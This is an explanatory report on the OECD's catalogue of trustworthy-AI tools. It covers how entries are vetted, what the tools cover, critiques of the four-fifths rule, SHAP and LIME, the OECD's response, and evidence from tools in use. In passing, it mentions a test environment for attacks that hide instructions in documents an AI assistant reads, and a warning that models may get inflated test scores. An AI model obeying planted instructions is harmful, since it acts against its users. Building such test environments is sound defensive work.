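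Staff may check a tool's description but not the tool itself, which would reconcile the statements. The plan in the 2021 report supports this reading, since it was to vet entries for "accuracy and neutrality of information". Some recent entries also support it, because they include remarks that a vendor would be unlikely to volunteer, such as that a product is at an early stage and does not certify compliance.

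This explanation works for neutrality but not for accuracy. In its disclosures for users, the OECD states that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of information from third parties. They ask contributors to do that. The safest assumption is that OECD staff have read a submitted entry but have not tested the tool.

The OECD explicitly states that a listing is not an endorsement, but vendors have an interest in interpreting it more generously. Lumenova AI called its inclusion a "recognition". Holistic AI, which also sells AI governance software, called several of its products "approved tools" when it announced that the OECD had accepted them.

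## What the catalogue contains and how reliable its entries are

The fullest count of the catalogue's contents is in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026), which examined all 938 tools that the catalogue held on 17 July 2025. These included 24 trust or quality marks, which are labels or certificates for AI systems that meet a set of criteria.

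Nobody seems to have published a later total. The OECD added at least 20 tools in the month to 12 November 2026, so the catalogue probably holds more than 1,000 by now, unless removals have kept pace.

### What the tools cover

Papademas and colleagues counted how many tools had each of the OECD's labels for objectives, such as fairness or safety, both overall and separately for technical, procedural and educational tools. For the 24 marks, they also counted the lifecycle stages covered, the intended users, the skills required and the promised benefits.

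Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability were much rarer. Transparency does not guarantee explainability, since a bank could publish a full description of its lending model and still be unable to explain to an applicant why the model rejected her.

Educational tools were the smallest class. Papademas and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because staff without training may fill in checklists mechanically. This may well happen at many companies, but the catalogue has few educational tools at least partly because its automatic collection from GitHub brings in only technical ones.

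The marks mostly cover testing and validation, or operation and monitoring. Few deal with planning a system or collecting its data, although a biased dataset is easier to fix before anyone trains a model on it. Most of the marks are meant for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and few for policymakers or public bodies. The researchers conclude that companies use the marks to regulate themselves.

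The finding about lifecycle stages is weaker than it looks. A mark certifies a system, so most of the checking naturally happens after the system exists. In their abstract, the researchers also extend the finding to "most tools and certifications", but they counted lifecycle stages only for the marks, which make up less than 3% of the tools.

The researchers acknowledge two other limits that apply to the whole study. They accepted the OECD's labels, and they counted entries without testing them, so a fairness toolkit with a serious bug counts as much toward the fairness total as one that works.

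The count of tools also excludes the catalogue's separate list of metrics, which includes SHAP, one of the best-known methods for explaining a model's output. The catalogue as a whole therefore covers explainability somewhat better than the count suggests.

Some of the gaps may be closing. Of the 20 tools in the OECD's list for October and November 2026, eight deal with security in some form, including a test environment for attacks that hide instructions in documents an AI assistant will read. In June 2026 the OECD added AI Energy Score, a project to rate the energy efficiency of AI models, which is the kind of sustainability tool the researchers found lacking. The gap in education remains, as only one of the 20 autumn entries has that label.

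More entries do not necessarily make the catalogue more useful, though. The June additions also included Amazon Nova Premier, which is itself an AI model. The entry describes how Amazon evaluated it for dangerous capabilities, but using Nova Premier would not give another company a way to evaluate its own model.

### An earlier test of quality

Kaye and Dixon (2023) had already examined whether such tools use sound methods in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, the non-profit research group that Dixon founded. Dixon had helped create the OECD catalogue, according to Andrews in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Kaye and Dixon both belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, so they were criticising a project they wanted to succeed.

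They searched for three methods that other researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule, a test for discrimination in hiring, and SHAP and LIME, two ways to explain a model's output. The search produced two results that are easy to confuse.

Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 items from around the world, of which 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of the 18, or just over 38%, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three methods. The seven included the OECD catalogue as a whole, as well as documents or software from Chile, India, Singapore and the United States.

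Fifteen of the catalogue's entries featured the disputed methods: nine used SHAP or a related method, three used LIME and three used the four-fifths rule.

Neither result is an error rate for the catalogue. The 38% describes a small group of tools, mostly from governments. There is no total from which to calculate a rate for the 15 entries. Kaye and Dixon also looked for only three methods, so other entries could have had worse problems that they didn't look for.

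### The four-fifths rule

The rule comes from the US government's 1978 guidelines on selecting employees. An employer divides each group's hiring rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 is generally evidence that the hiring procedure disadvantages that group.

| Hired from group A | Hired from group B | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | Fails |
| 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.8 | Passes |
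| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | Passes |

The first employer fails, but would pass with one more hire from group B. With so few people, the result could easily be due to chance. If the employer had picked eight of the 20 applicants by lottery, one group would have been at least two hires ahead about 65% of the time. The third employer passes despite hiring 800 fewer people from group B, a gap that a lottery would almost never produce.

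Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still be unlawful, and a larger one may be lawful. In June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start. Kaye and Dixon object that programmers have coded the 80% threshold without these qualifications, and that people now apply it outside hiring and outside the United States.

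In the earlier example, the bank's model approves 96% of creditworthy applicants across the city but only 91% in one district. Dividing 91 by 96 gives about 0.95, which passes comfortably even though the five-point gap exceeds the bank's own two-point limit.

The three catalogue entries that use the rule are Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing. Users may not notice the rule because it is in the research behind the software, not its name. The case against AI Fairness 360, which IBM developed, is narrower than the case against the other two because it concerns only one of the software's several methods for reducing bias, the "disparate impact remover".

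### What SHAP and LIME explain

SHAP builds on work by Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1951 how to divide the credit for a team's result among its players. In SHAP, the players are a model's inputs, such as income, and the team's result is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose that the bank's average applicant scores 600 points, that one applicant scores 540, and that the model uses only income and district. With only her income, the expected score would be 580. With only her district, it would be 570. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages their effects:

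- Income lowers the score by 20 points if it comes first (600 to 580) and by 30 if it comes second (570 to 540). Its share is −25.
- District lowers the score by 30 points if it comes first (600 to 570) and by 40 if it comes second (580 to 540). Its share is −35.

The two shares add up to the 60 points that separate her from the average.

LIME, which dates from 2016, creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data at random, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the scores. The formula approximates how the model scores people very similar to her.

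Both methods usually explain one output at a time, and that explanation may not hold for other outputs. District lowered this applicant's score by 35 points, but the model might ignore district for anyone with a high income. A manager who read only the explanations for well-paid applicants would then conclude that district did not matter.

Kaye and Dixon also point out that SHAP's results depend on which inputs the analyst treats as separate players, that LIME uses random samples and so can produce a different explanation for the same applicant on a second run, and that people can manipulate the explanations. In a survey they cite, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values meant, and some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular. This is worrying for a catalogue that selects GitHub projects by popularity.

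### Whether citing a disputed method is a fault

Kaye and Dixon's count includes very different kinds of use. Singapore's AI Verify software runs SHAP, while a US government accountability framework only mentions AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider. Singapore's monetary authority is also among the seven, although it warns in one document that SHAP, LIME and similar techniques "may themselves introduce bias".

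Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that experts disagree about how well the methods work, and respectable organisations continue to recommend them. The British government's collection of assurance techniques, a partner of the OECD catalogue, includes Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management*, a case study built on SHAP. The Alan Turing Institute's *SHapley Additive exPlanations* suggests comparing SHAP values across applicants to audit a loan model. Comparing many explanations reveals more about a model than examining one, which partly answers the objection about single outputs.

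At least one of the 15 entries, Data Shapley, also seems to be on the list mainly because of its mathematics. According to its catalogue entry, it estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. It does not explain individual decisions, so the complaint about explaining a whole model from one output does not apply.

A catalogue of tools for explaining AI would be odd without SHAP, but it should state the known limits of the methods it lists. The criticism holds here because, in February 2026, the OECD's entry still described SHAP as a "theoretically sound approach for interpreting complex models" and gave no warning about misreading it.

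The entry also wrongly lists "feature independence" among the desirable properties that SHAP satisfies. Independence is an assumption behind some ways of calculating SHAP values, and it often fails in practice. Income and district, for example, are usually related. A bank that relied on the entry could mistake a weakness of the method for a guarantee.

In December 2025, the OECD's *Aequitas* entry described the toolkit as "intuitive and easy to use" and did not mention the four-fifths rule. The OECD can evidently do better, because its entry for equal performance explains how that metric can backfire. Two or three similar sentences in each of the 15 entries would have addressed most of the criticism.

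### Perset's reply

Perset responded to the report within about two months. In Andrews's paraphrase, she said that the OECD knew of the concerns and agreed with them, that it could not vet every tool, and that it did not endorse or recommend the tools in the catalogue. She added that the OECD was working on a way for people to notify it of possible problems with a tool. The OECD also took feedback on particular tools and on options for testing methods such as SHAP and LIME by deliberate attack (red-teaming).

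The answer was candid, and its point about capacity is reasonable. Testing hundreds of software packages would take a laboratory, and the OECD has a small secretariat for this work. But it can add a caveat that is already in the published research without testing anything. Saying that a listing is not an endorsement is also a weaker defence for projects that the OECD's own software collects from GitHub, since the OECD chose to list those without anyone asking.

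In *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Kaye acknowledged the OECD's response but argued that organisations should evaluate tools before publishing them, especially if governments look to those organisations for guidance. She and Dixon had proposed a fuller catalogue template that would add the context in which a tool is suitable, evidence that it is valid and reliable, user ratings, and who paid for it. The first two items would have exposed the problem with the four-fifths rule.

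The OECD does not appear to have built the reporting channel that Perset described. As of July 2026, its FAQ mentions no such channel and has only a general contact link. Metric entries have a modification link that might let users propose corrections, but the SHAP entry had that link and still lacked a warning.

The nearest substitute is the OECD's form for use cases, which allows up to 1,000 words and includes a question about how the tool compares with others the user tried. This could work well for someone with a lot to report, but it is a lot of work for a programmer who has spotted one misleading sentence. Nobody had submitted a use case for Aequitas by December 2025, two years after Kaye and Dixon criticised it.

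### Evidence from tools in use

In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) studied governance tools in Canada, Chile and Singapore. She concluded that tools need adequate assessment before release, but that some shortcomings may become apparent only when people use them in context.

Summaries in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance* give two examples. After agencies had used Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which Perset had once named as a promising model, Canadian officials revised its criteria and scoring. In Chile, the agency for social security and medical insurance had trouble deciding how much weight to give discriminatory effects relative to a vendor's price. A reviewer who read only the Chilean bidding template could easily have missed that problem.

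Neither example involves the OECD catalogue, and there seems to be no study of whether the catalogue changes what companies do. People do know about it, since vendors advertise their listings and researchers analyse the entries. The SHAP entry displays 18,717 citations and 11,500 GitHub stars, but those figures measure interest in SHAP and would be much the same if the catalogue did not exist. Better evidence would be a company that found a tool in the catalogue, used it and reduced a measurable harm, which is the kind of example the use cases were meant to supply.

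Even a sound metric can mislead if the test does not resemble real life. Lee Tiedrich, who led the Duke students' work on the catalogue, discussed this problem in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (31 July 2026), an OECD guest post that does not necessarily reflect the OECD's views. Tiedrich cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, which warns that models may get inflated test scores or that the test environment may differ too much from where people will use the system.

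Some newer tools address the first problem. TrustEval, which the OECD added in November 2026, generates new test data for every run, so a model cannot score well just because the questions were in its training data. The second problem is harder to solve with a tool from a catalogue, because a bank would still have to check the results against its own applicants.
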